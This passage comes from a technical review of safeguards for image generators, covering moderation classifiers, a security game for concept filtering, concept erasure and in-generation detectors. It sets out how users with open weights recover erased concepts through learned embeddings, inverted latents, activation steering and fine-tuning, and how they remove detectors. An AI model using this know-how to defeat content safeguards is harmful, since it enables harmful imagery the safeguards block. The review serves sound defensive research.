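For sexual content, OpenAI's system missed about seven in ten harmful pictures. Yet its AUC was high, so many of the missed pictures scored above most harmless ones but below the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but raise more false alarms. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that moderation systems have fundamental gaps at every threshold. Their figures support this for stereotypes and hate speech, where OpenAI's system has no dedicated category and its scores barely separate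 harmful pictures from harmless ones. The support is much weaker for sexual content, where much of the problem seems to be the choice of threshold.

Accuracy also varies between systems. On sexual content, Amazon's Rekognition had a recall of 70.7 percent and a precision of 64.7 percent, while Google's ShieldGemma ranked pictures no better than chance. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the classifier that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 agreed with human labels on 59.0 percent of 400 generated pictures, compared with 89.2 percent for the best of the three classifiers tested.

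### A game between a user and a model

So far, each filter has judged one picture once. A determined user can try again, and someone with the weights can also change the model between tries. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) describe this as a security game, a method from cryptography in which a system is secure if an opponent has almost no chance of winning. They designed the game for abuse material and ran their experiments on a harmless stand-in, but the rules work for any concept. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from drawing teapots.

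The user picks an adaptation $T$, such as fine-tuning or no change at all, which turns the model $M$ into $M'$. The user also picks how to draw prompts ($P$) and starting noise ($Z$). Each round draws one prompt $p$ and one noise sample $z$, generates $x = M'(p, z)$ and labels the result. The user wins the round if the label is the desired one, which can range from "teapot" to something more specific and harder to produce, such as "photorealistic blue teapot".

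| The user's choice | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts $P$ | Free, though the operator may refuse some | Free |
| Starting noise $Z$ | Normally left to the service's random draw | Free |
| Adaptation $T$ | Normally none, or a fine-tuning service the operator offers | Free |

Most internal edits fit this scheme. Starting from an inverted latent is a choice of $Z$. A fixed steering direction can count as an adaptation because a user could save it in the weights. A direction that varies from step to step fits only if $T$ includes any change to the program that runs the model, which is a broader reading than Creţu and colleagues use.

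### How many tries it takes

Let $r$ be the user's chance of winning one round. The chance of losing a round is $1-r$, so the chance of losing $n$ independent rounds in a row is $(1-r)^n$. A user who wants at least one success with probability $\alpha$ therefore needs

$$1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha$$

Moving terms around gives $(1-r)^n \le 1-\alpha$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-r)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

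$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

Creţu and colleagues call the smallest such $n$ the number of queries, $Q_\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.95$ and one picture in five shows a teapot ($r = 0.2$), the right-hand side is 13.4, so the user needs 14 tries. If a safeguard lowers $r$ to 0.02, the right-hand side is 148.3 and the user needs 149. For small $r$, $Q_{0.95}$ is close to $3/r$, so making success ten times rarer makes the search about ten times longer.

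The same formula shows how an output classifier's errors affect the number of tries a user needs. A classifier that catches 90 percent of teapots lowers the chance of getting a teapot on each try from 0.2 to 0.02, which raises the number of tries from 14 to 149. At a recall of 30.4 percent, the number rises only to 20. Both calculations assume that the classifier's errors are unrelated from one picture to the next. If it regularly misses teapots in watercolor, a user who discovers this can ask for watercolors and succeed in fewer tries.

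On a hosted service, 149 tries also leave a record. The classifier would block about 27 teapot images, which should be enough for account monitoring to detect. A private computer keeps no such record that others can read.

### Why open weights shift attention to the first step

Tries matter to a user mainly because they take time. Creţu and colleagues therefore ask whether a given user strategy meets the condition

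$$t_1 + t_2 \cdot Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time needed to adapt the model, $t_2$ is the time needed to generate and label one picture, and $t_{\max}$ is how long the developer wants the user's search to take. They suggest a long period, such as 20 years.

If each picture takes 10 seconds, which is realistic for a small current model on a gaming graphics card, 14 tries take a little over two minutes and 149 take about 25 minutes. To keep one card busy for 20 years, the developer would have to reduce $r$ to about one in 21 million. So a safeguard can look impressive as a percentage and still delay a patient user by less than half an hour.

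With a hosted model that offers no adaptation, $t_1$ is zero and the developer has to make $Q_\alpha$ very large. With open weights, the user can adapt the model instead. Suppose the developer lowers $r$ to one in 10,000, so that a teapot takes about 30,000 tries, or three and a half days. If an hour of fine-tuning brings $r$ back to 0.2, the user has a teapot after 62 minutes. Lowering $r$ further in the original model does not delay this user unless it also makes the adaptation slower.

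For open-weight models, Creţu and colleagues therefore want $t_1$ to be close to $t_{\max}$, so that a successful adaptation takes about as much effort as training a model from scratch. Existing methods fall far short of this. In the team's experiments on a single graphics card, fine-tuning took 16 minutes and teaching the model a particular person took 36 minutes.

Internal edits can also have a low $t_1$. Null-text inversion and textual inversion, for example, take minutes or hours. The condition also describes one user working alone, but if somebody publishes an adapter or a learned embedding, $t_1$ for the next person is just the download time.

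Experiments based on the game can show that a model fails the condition, but not that it passes for every user. One strategy that succeeds quickly is enough to show failure. Even if every tested strategy is slow, another combination of $T$, $P$ and $Z$ may be fast, and nobody can try them all. Creţu and colleagues add that image generators are not yet understood well enough in theory to prove that a model passes.

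### Safeguards in the model, around it and before release

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* divides safeguards by where they operate. Model-based safeguards are built into the weights, for example by filtering the training data or fine-tuning the model to resist tampering. Scaffolding-based safeguards are separate tools that a developer releases alongside the model, including input and output filters and monitors of its internal activity. Procedural safeguards are the developer's decisions and practices, such as commissioning an audit, releasing a model in stages, checking who the customers are, or keeping the weights private.

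The Institute's division, though written for general-purpose AI, fits the teapot game well. A model-based safeguard can lower $r$ or raise $t_1$ for everyone who downloads the weights. Scaffolding affects only people who run it. A procedural safeguard can determine who gets $M$, or what the developer learns about it before release.

Detectors that read latents or activations during generation are part of the scaffolding. They have access to some of the evidence that a prompt filter lacks, which could make them valuable on a company's server. But on a private computer, a user who can change the activations can also delete the detector.

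Scaffolding is still useful. The UK AI Security Institute recommends it as protection against accidental harm and unsophisticated users, and as something companies can build into their products. A web shop that generates product pictures with an open-weight model has good reason to keep the filters on, and its customers cannot turn them off.

The Institute recommends giving auditors the weights, because tests that only send inputs and inspect outputs cannot measure what happens after someone modifies the model. The outside tests of FLUX.2 had this limitation.

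### Possible edits and actual use

The argument from access concerns what a user could do with a given level of access, not how often people use internal edits to get around a safeguard. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally and that researchers struggle to track how people use them. An output classifier needs only the finished picture $x$, so it can work whether a teapot came from a prompt or from a steering direction. But $x$ alone need not reveal which was used, so it is little help in counting internal edits.

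The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but it identifies highly motivated users as a continuing concern. It lists the real-world effectiveness of technical protections against misuse as a key evidence gap.

Internal edits are also probably rare among people who misuse these models, because someone who runs an unrestricted model at home can leave out the filters and type an ordinary prompt. They would have reason to edit latents or activations mainly when the weights themselves no longer respond to the prompt, as in a model whose developer has tried to erase the concept.

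## Experiments on removing concepts from a model

Concept erasure changes a model's weights, so it applies even to people who would never run a filter. Researchers often test it on harmless subjects such as cats, churches and the styles of famous painters. An erased model may stop drawing teapots when someone types "teapot" but still be able to draw them, and much of the recent research tries to determine whether the ability is gone.

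### How three methods work

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, runs classifier-free guidance backward. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trained a model to steer away from a concept when the prompt names it:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

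Here $\theta_0$ is a frozen copy of the original weights, $\theta$ is the version in training, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the original model predicts noise of 0.5 with no prompt and 0.8 with "teapot". With $\eta = 1$, the training target is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, so the word learns to move the picture away from teapots as strongly as it used to move it toward them. The developer needs no pictures of teapots, because the model generates half-finished ones during training. Training takes 1,000 small updates. By comparison, Gandikota and colleagues put the training time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered pictures at 150,000 graphics-card hours.

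The effect of erasure depends on which weights the developer trains. Cross-attention layers respond to the words in the prompt, while other layers help to draw a car even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Training only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removed Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him and left other painters' styles mostly intact. Training the remaining layers (ESD-u) removed the style more widely, and took some of it out of other painters' pictures too. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that even a user with the weights could not get around the erasure, but later experiments have not supported this.

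UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculated new cross-attention weights directly, in less than a minute. The matrix $W$, which turns a word vector into a key or a value, should minimize

$$\sum_{i \in E}\|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\|^2$$

The set $E$ contains the words to erase and $P$ the words to preserve. Each $c$ is a word vector, and $v_i^*$ is the output the developer wants from an erased word. For an artist's name, this could be the old output for "art". The best $W$ has an exact formula:

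$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\,c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

Editing a model's response to one word can unintentionally change its response to another, as a toy case with two-number word vectors shows. Let "teapot" be $(1, 0)$, "cup" be $(0, 1)$ and the old weights be $(5, 1)$, so that "teapot" gives 5 and "cup" gives 1. A developer who wants "teapot" to give 2 and "cup" to stay the same gets the new weights $(2, 1)$. But "jug", at $(0.8, 0.6)$, also drops, from 4.6 to 2.2. The developer could add "jug" to the preserved words, and real vectors have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to change some words while preserving others. That room is still limited. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased up to 100 artists with little loss of quality, but at 500 the pictures no longer matched their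 prompts well and looked much less like real ones.

The toy case also suggests how a concept could survive the edit. The edit barely affects words whose vectors have little in common with "teapot", and a description of a teapot may consist entirely of such words. In *Receler*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) make this objection to methods that edit only how the cross-attention layers process text. A model edited to remove "car" may still draw a jeep, because the edit did not link jeeps to cars.

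Receler inserts a small network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Together, the erasers are 0.37 percent of the denoiser's size, and they learn ESD's backward guidance while the original weights stay fixed. A mask made from attention maps helps keep them from changing parts of the picture where the concept does not appear. Training alternates between learning a text embedding that brings the concept back and adjusting the erasers until that embedding stops working. Because the erasers are an added part, a developer releasing open weights would have to build them in so that users could not leave them out.

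### Gone, or only disconnected from its name?

The jeep problem is common. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 206 concepts and tested five erasure methods with prompts that describe a concept without naming it. Most methods did noticeably worse on these than on prompts containing the name. A model with "dog" erased could still draw one from a description of its tail and temperament. Most methods also did more damage to concepts that look like the erased one than to randomly chosen ones, as happened to the jug. A less expected side effect was that the edited models leaned further toward depicting men and white people than the original did.

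Descriptions are still text, and all three methods were designed with text in mind. M-ErasureBench, by Weng and colleagues, also covers learned embeddings and inverted latents. It applies ESD, UCE and Receler to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, with ten everyday classes. These are the percentages of pictures in which its object detector found the erased concept:

| Input | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Receler |
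|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embeddings learned on the original model | – | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embeddings learned on the erased model | – | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latents inverted with the original model | – | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latents inverted with the erased model | – | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

The figures for latents come from the most severe of four prompt settings. In the mildest setting, with full access to the erased model, the concept still appeared more than half the time with each of the three methods.

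With plain prompts, erasure works fairly well on average, but results vary widely between concepts. After erasure with Receler, dogs still appeared in 2.0 percent of pictures and automobiles in 50.7 percent. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles vary too much in appearance to suppress easily. Receler's adversarial training clearly helps against hostile prompts and learned embeddings. As expected, it does almost nothing against latents inverted with the erased model, because the attacks it was trained against were all text embeddings.

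UCE's score for inverted latents hardly depends on which model performed the inversion. This also fits UCE's design, because UCE changes how the model responds to particular words, and the prompt in that setting contained none of them.

Weng and colleagues say that full access to the erased model is rarely realistic. That is true of a hosted service, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to it. If a developer erases the concept before the first release and keeps the original model private, the rows that rely on the original are the less realistic ones.

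### What a recovered picture proves

A high rate of reproducing airplanes from inverted latents does not by itself show that the model retains the concept, because each latent was computed from a picture of an airplane and contains much of the information in that picture. *TINA+* (2026) reports an extreme case in which null-text inversion produced recognizable pictures from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the subject. That result does not apply directly to the experiment by Weng and colleagues, who used plain DDIM inversion, which adjusts much less.

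*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) addresses the concern that inversion is too powerful a test. In one check on a model from which churches had been removed, a picture of a church was cut into parts, scrambled and inverted. When the parts of the resulting copy were put back in order, it still resembled a church by one measure, although a classifier no longer recognized it. The scrambled picture needed a less likely starting latent than the intact one, and its copy was less exact. This difference is some evidence that the model still had knowledge of churches. However, the check only compares one picture with its own scrambled version, so it shows little about how much the model knows.

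Learned embeddings give better evidence that the erased concepts remain in the model, because generation starts from fresh random noise and the model has to produce a new picture instead of copying an old one. An embedding carries some information from its sample pictures, but a single short vector can hold only a little, so the denoiser must supply the rest. ESD's rise from 26.5 to 91.1 percent is therefore hard to explain unless the model kept most of its ability to draw these objects.

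The result with learned embeddings matters more in practice, because a learned embedding can produce any number of new airplane pictures. Someone who inverts a picture of an airplane already has that picture and gains something only by changing it.

### A repair that runs during generation

Weng and colleagues propose a defense called IRECE. Partway through generation, it uses attention maps to find the region of the latent where the erased concept is forming. It then overwrites that region with fresh noise and lets the erased model continue:

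$$z_t^* = (1-m)\odot z_t + m \odot \xi$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the concept appears, and $\xi$ is random noise. The formula resembles inpainting in which the program chooses the mask. In the tests, airplanes and ships mostly disappeared into the background, while other content replaced cats and horses.

The abstract says that IRECE lowers reproduction "by up to 40%" in the hardest setting. The detailed results show larger gains:

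| Method | Without IRECE | With IRECE | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9% | 35.1% | 57.8 | 62% |
| Receler | 94.4% | 42.2% | 52.2 | 55% |
| UCE | 94.9% | 54.4% | 40.5 | 43% |

The figure of 40 is in percentage points and is the smallest of the three improvements, so "at least 40 points" would have been accurate. Even with these improvements, the concept appeared in 35 to 54 percent of the pictures, depending on the method. IRECE is also separate code, so it suits a hosted editing tool better than a model that people run at home.

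### Avoidance and destruction

An image model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a string of random letters. So when an erased model produces a landscape for the prompt "dog", it may have lost all knowledge of dogs, or it may only be treating the word as gibberish. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of erasure on this distinction. In avoidance, the model steers away from the concept but keeps the underlying knowledge. In destruction, the concept becomes so unlikely that the model can no longer produce it, even when guided toward it.

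The experiments compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three painting styles. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its error on the concept. The task-vector method first trains a model to be better at the concept, then subtracts that change from the original weights. RECE repeats the kind of edit UCE makes, targeting embeddings that bring the concept back, and STEREO combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning.

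With ordinary prompts, every method looked good. A classifier recognized the erased concept in at most 4.4 percent of pictures. Learned embeddings separated the methods sharply:

| Method | Erased concept recognized, with learned embeddings | Unrelated concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% |
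| Task vectors | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The methods that best resist recovery of a removed concept also do the most damage to the model's pictures of unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognized unrelated concepts in 52.2 percent of pictures, compared with 75.0 percent after UCE. The classifier is imperfect even on the unedited model's pictures, where it recognized the target concepts 78.0 percent of the time in a related test.

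More thorough erasure does more damage to the rest of the model, but the two are far from proportional. Moving from UCE to ESD-u cuts recovery by 39 points and lowers performance on unrelated concepts by under 5. Moving from ESD-u to task vectors cuts recovery by another 26 points but lowers performance on unrelated concepts by 10. A developer could reasonably accept the first tradeoff and refuse the second, depending on how harmful the erased concept is. Erasing one brand's logo, for example, would hardly justify a model that fails at many other pictures.

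Lu and colleagues also found the difference in what the models drew in place of the removed concept. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to draw one closely related replacement, while those edited with either version of ESD drew a variety of unrelated pictures. This matches the theory, since a model that still follows the prompt but cannot generate the concept should repeatedly draw the same related one.

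The categories overlap, however. A model edited with task vectors resisted learned embeddings well, but it could still complete a recognizable *Starry Night* when given part of the painting. A model edited with STEREO produced the erased concept in 3.2 percent of cases when finishing pictures that the original model had barely begun, and in 21.2 percent when the original had done twice as many steps. Because the original model supplied part of those pictures, the test measures a combination of what the edited model retained and what the original contributed.

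The inpainting scores have the same problem in a stronger form. The classifier judged the whole picture, including the part the model received, so it could recognize a church with a patch over its door whatever the model painted there. After gradient ascent, it recognized the concept in 61.7 percent of filled-in pictures, compared with 0.6 percent for learned embeddings. A second score, which compares only the masked area with the concept's name, is more informative. It fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. Lu and colleagues judged that gradient ascent and STEREO filled in little or nothing meaningful.

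It is unclear what perfect erasure would be. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that forgets Van Gogh should also forget Edvard Munch, whose style is related. Counting damage to Munch's style as a side effect assumes that it should not. They did not test actions, relationships or abstract ideas such as violence, which have no single look to remove.

### Putting activations back

Activation steering is another way to look for what remains of an erased concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) took directions from the original model's activations and added them to those of erased copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, made with six erasure methods. They left the weights and prompts unchanged. By their main measure, the concept came back in 21 of 23 combinations of method and everyday object, but only 5 of 19 for painting styles and 9 of 20 for characters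 and logos. Random directions of the same kind rarely had any effect.

These counts are generous because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the audit for each combination and counted the better result, and they had already seen some of the test results when they chose parts of the design. When they fixed everything in advance and tried again with cats and UCE, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures, about 15 percent, compared with 76 percent in the first round. It found none with random directions. The effect is probably real, but much smaller than in the headline table.

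Successes are hard to interpret because the direction comes from a model with the concept intact, such as a cat, and the direction can produce that concept even when the prompt never asks for it. The erased model may still contain knowledge of cats, or the direction may be supplying the information needed to draw one. Shi and colleagues say that how much knowledge is left in the model is unresolved. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a different direction or layer might have worked. A simpler kind of direction did bring back some of the styles that their method missed.

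They also checked the detector against human judgments, which few of these experiments do. Three raters judged whether 20 steered pictures and 20 controls showed a recognizable cat in the scene the prompt described. Ten steered pictures and one control did. Elsewhere in the study, the detector had given high scores to pictures with cat fur but no cat.

### Newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, partly for practical reasons. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) relies on this older model for computational efficiency and includes only a preliminary study on the newer FLUX. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) add in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that many training-based methods assume the older network design and become computationally demanding on models with billions of parameters. Quick edits like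 UCE's are easier to apply to newer models, but they leave traces of the concept when they are weak and degrade the images when they are strong.

Their alternative, BLOCK, replaces a single layer that the encoded prompt must pass through to reach the generator. The replacement imitates the old layer but splits the signal into separate features, so that a developer can redirect those belonging to one concept. On the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev, BLOCK beat rival methods by up to 21 percentage points at removing styles, and it withstood adversarial prompts. Kumar and colleagues call the change impossible to remove, even for someone with the weights. That seems too strong, because FLUX.1-dev is public with its original layer intact, and a safeguard that acts on the encoded prompt would not obviously affect a concept introduced through a latent.

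Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested their method, *OPSD-Erase*, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image, a flow-matching model. They argue that earlier methods train on the wrong examples, because an edited model follows a different path from noise to picture than the original did and may reach latents that never came up in training. OPSD-Erase therefore lets the edited model generate, then corrects it at the latents it visits. In a test that replaced cats with dogs in Stable Diffusion 1.4, cats appeared in about 1 percent of OPSD-Erase's pictures even with unfamiliar wording, compared with 38 percent for UCE.

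The trade-off also appears on Z-Image. When Zheng and colleagues adapted ESD to remove seven broad categories of unsafe content at once, the share of flagged pictures fell from 12.2 to 1.3 percent, but the score on GenEval, which measures whether pictures contain the objects named in the prompt, fell from 61.21 to 14.48. OPSD-Erase left more flagged pictures, 4.1 percent, but kept a GenEval score of 55.23. The adapted ESD kept a score of 54.05 when it removed only one category, so the breadth of the target seems to matter as much as the method.

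A low rate of flagged pictures can mean that a model has mostly stopped producing coherent pictures. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that common yes-or-no classifiers often score the noise from a collapsed model as safe. They instead use a vision-language model with a separate label for pictures that no longer match the prompt.

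Results on newer models look more hopeful when both erasure and the preservation of other content are measured. On Stable Diffusion 3, the method in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) raised the average erasure rate from 31.42 to 96.83 percent, while the score for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts fell only from 25.37 to 24.83. The starting erasure rate means that the test counted the concept as absent from nearly a third of the unedited model's pictures. People have judged a few results directly, including in *EraseAnything++* (2026), where 20 participants compared methods on newer transformers and rated that paper's method the most balanced, especially for preserving unrelated content.

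None of these studies repeats M-ErasureBench on a current model. BLOCK and OPSD-Erase were shown to succeed only against prompts, and Zheng and colleagues consider only attackers who use prompts. The closest thing to a test of internal edits is a small pilot by Shi and colleagues on FLUX.1-schnell, in which the erased concept was a breed of dog. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 steered pictures and in 8 of 48 pictures made with a random direction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Newer models may be harder to probe this way, or the pilot may have used poor steering directions.

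Zheng and colleagues also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, because retraining can in principle bring any concept back. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that researchers have paid limited attention to whether erasure lasts through later training, even though fine-tuning is among the most common uses of open weights.

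## Experiments on safeguards that read or steer the generation process

Concept erasure changes the weights before anyone uses the model. Defenders can instead leave the weights alone and use detection or steering during generation, which work with the same latents and activations that internal edits change. Nearly all the experiments on these two methods use written prompts, so they provide more evidence about how the methods handle difficult requests than about how they handle internal edits.

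### What a half-finished picture reveals

A detector that acts early saves more computing but has less evidence to work with. In a flow model, the latent at time $t$ is roughly a mixture of the clean latent and noise:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

With 50 equal steps, $t$ is 0.9 after step 5 and 0.6 after step 20. Suppose a teapot adds 1 to every cell of the clean latent that it covers, and the noise has a typical size of 1. After step 5, the teapot contributes 0.1 to each cell and the noise contributes about 0.9, so the teapot can't be detected from any single cell. Averaging over 100 cells cuts the noise to 0.09, which makes the rough shape barely visible. After step 20, the teapot contributes 0.4 against averaged noise of 0.06, so the outline is clear. Noise still hides a maker's mark that covers only one cell, because there are no other cells to average over.

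Stopping after step 5 skips 90 percent of the steps, and stopping after step 20 skips 60 percent. Checking the finished picture skips none.

In the early steps, a detector can get more information from what the denoiser computes than from the latent. The denoiser receives the prompt at every step, so its output reflects the request as well as the picture so far. This helps with disguised requests, but it also means that a detector that flags an image very early is working more like an improved prompt filter than an image check.

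### Four detectors

In-Generation Detection (IGD) uses the noise that the denoiser predicts to detect unsafe content. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fed the prediction from step 5 of 50 into a five-layer classifier. Accuracy on ordinary unsafe prompts was 91.0 percent at step 5, 80.8 percent at step 15 and 90.3 percent at step 50. If the classifier had relied mainly on the emerging picture, accuracy should have risen more or less steadily, so at step 5 it was probably responding to the prompt. The classifier may also have partly learned to distinguish writing styles, because the unsafe prompts came from a collection of inappropriate requests and the harmless ones from a set of photo captions.

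*FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns the latent back into a rough picture with a linear formula, $\hat{x} = Wz_t + b$, because a generator's normal decoder is slow and needs a lot of memory. A hundred pairs of latents and pictures were enough to fit $W$ and $b$ for a generator, and the formula produced a recognizable sketch of 128 by 128 pixels. A filter then removes the fine detail, where noise dominates, and the filtered sketch goes to an image classifier. The classifier was trained on nearly finished pictures first and noisier ones later. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 near the end of generation.

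Because every model's latents end up as ordinary pictures, one FlowGuard classifier can work with several generators, with only a new $W$ and $b$ for each. The classifier worked well on two of the four generators left out of its training, but it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from the other two, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

*InGuard* checks both the text and the latent. It grades the encoded prompt before generation, blocks the worst requests and adjusts the embeddings of borderline ones, so that the user may still get a safe picture. The adjustment turned between 30 and 68 percent of unsafe results into safe ones, depending on the model. Around the halfway point, a second classifier looks for anything that got through. It reads an estimate of the finished latent, which in a flow model amounts to taking all the remaining steps at once:

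$$\hat{z}_0 = z_t - t\,v_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The generator has already computed the velocity, so the estimate takes almost no extra compute. On a nine-step generator, the estimate showed a recognizable scene by the third or fourth step, while the latent still looked like noise. The classifier's F1 score on these estimates was within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of a similar classifier's score on finished pictures.

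The newest of the four detectors, from October 2026, takes advantage of classifier-free guidance, which already runs the denoiser twice per step, with and without the prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, took the activations of one layer from both runs and subtracted them:

$$D_t = H_t^{c} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

The difference shows what the prompt contributes at that step. Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI) records only the difference's average and typical size for each channel of the layer, at steps 5, 10 and 15. A linear classifier turns these numbers into a score, and the run is stopped if the score passes a threshold set on a separate group of harmless prompts. Step 5 alone was informative, but with the threshold fixed in advance it raised false alarms on 15.9 percent of harmless prompts. Using all three steps reduced this to 4.2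 percent. The method requires a generator that uses guidance, because a generator that runs the denoiser only once per step has no second result to subtract.

| Detector | When it decides | Detection | False alarms | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Step 5 of 50 | 92.5% average accuracy | 16.8% when set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts | Described as negligible, without a measurement |
| FlowGuard | Step 20 of 50 in the main test | F1 of 0.86–0.90 on familiar generators, 0.74–0.88 on new ones | About 8–28%, calculated from the other scores | Decoding takes 0.2 seconds instead of 8.1 |
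| InGuard | Before generation, then 44–50% of the way through | 97.9–98.8% of all requests end safely | 2.6–4.5% of harmless requests blocked or altered | Skips 50–55.6% of steps when the second check stops a run |
| CSTI | Step 15 of 50 | Catches 92.4–95.8% of unsafe prompts, depending on the generator | Set to 5% | Cuts the time for a stopped run by 61–72% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. Yang, Fan and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate for FlowGuard, so the table gives the range implied by their accuracy, precision and recall. InGuard's figure of 50 to 55.6 percent is measured in denoising steps rather than time, and excludes the computation used by its own classifiers.

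Li and colleagues compared CSTI with IGD, with both set to a 5 percent false alarm rate. IGD caught 90.8 percent of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 75.9 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where CSTI caught 92.4 percent. A drop that large suggests that predicted noise is a weaker signal in newer models, even though researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. Li and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. After some extra training on similar examples, CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3 percent of them on the older model and 8.3 percent on the newer one. An ordinary text classifier flagged 38.4 percent.

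None of the four main evaluations included inverted latents or steered activations, so how the detectors would respond to internal edits can only be inferred. FlowGuard examines the latent itself, so a teapot should appear in its sketch whether it came from a prompt or an inverted photograph. CSTI measures what the prompt contributes, and both of its runs share the same latent, so a teapot that comes from the latent may produce a weaker signal.

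### What an alarm is worth

When most requests are harmless, a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate can block more harmless pictures than unsafe ones. Suppose a hosted service receives 10,000 requests, of which 2 percent are unsafe. If the detector catches 94.5 percent of unsafe requests, CSTI's overall average, it would stop 189 unsafe pictures and 490 harmless ones, so nearly three in four of the blocked pictures would be harmless.

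Early stopping also saves less computing than one might expect from the headline figures, because only the runs the detector stops are cut short. At step 15 of 50, stopping those 189 unsafe pictures saves about 1.3 percent of the service's denoising steps. Stopping the 490 harmless ones saves another 3.4 percent, but many of those users will try again.

An operator could instead finish generating the flagged images and pass them to an output classifier. This uses the compute that stopping early would save, but it adds a second check. Given these numbers, it seems the better response to an early flag unless the detector's confidence is very high. Adjusting borderline prompts, as InGuard does, is another way to avoid refusing requests outright.

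### Steering images

Steering returns a picture instead of a refusal, but adding a fixed direction to the activations can also spoil pictures that were harmless to begin with. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this with Conditioned Activation Transport, or CAT:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(\bar h)\,[\,T(\bar h) - \bar h\,]$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation across the tokens, and $T$ is a small network that estimates a safe version of it. The gate $g$ is 1 if the activation resembles those from unsafe prompts; otherwise it is 0 and nothing changes. They trained $T$ on pairs of prompts that describe almost the same scene, one safe and one unsafe, and penalized it for changing activations that were already safe.

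On the image model Z-Image, the share of unsafe results fell from 33.9 to 7.0 percent. On Infinity, which builds pictures from tokens and has no noisy latent, it fell from 31.7 to 4.8 percent. Scores for how well harmless pictures matched their prompts barely changed. A linear method from earlier research reduced unsafe results further, to 2.6 percent on both models, but it lowered the matching score from 0.35 to 0.22 on Z-Image and from 0.33 to 0.16 on Infinity. In one setting without a gate, the linear method produced little more than noise, so none of its pictures were unsafe.

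CAT's advantage over the simplest steering is less clear. The test used 230 unsafe prompts, so 7.0 percent is 16 pictures. Adding a plain difference of averages, with a basic gate, left 22 unsafe pictures on Z-Image and had a slightly better matching score. CAT's best result on Z-Image came without the gate, which suggests that the training penalty already keeps $T$ from making unnecessary changes. The automated judge was ShieldGemma 2, from a family of classifiers that did no better than chance on sexual pictures in the comparison by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. The large reductions are probably real, but differences of a few pictures between methods mean little.

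### Steering video

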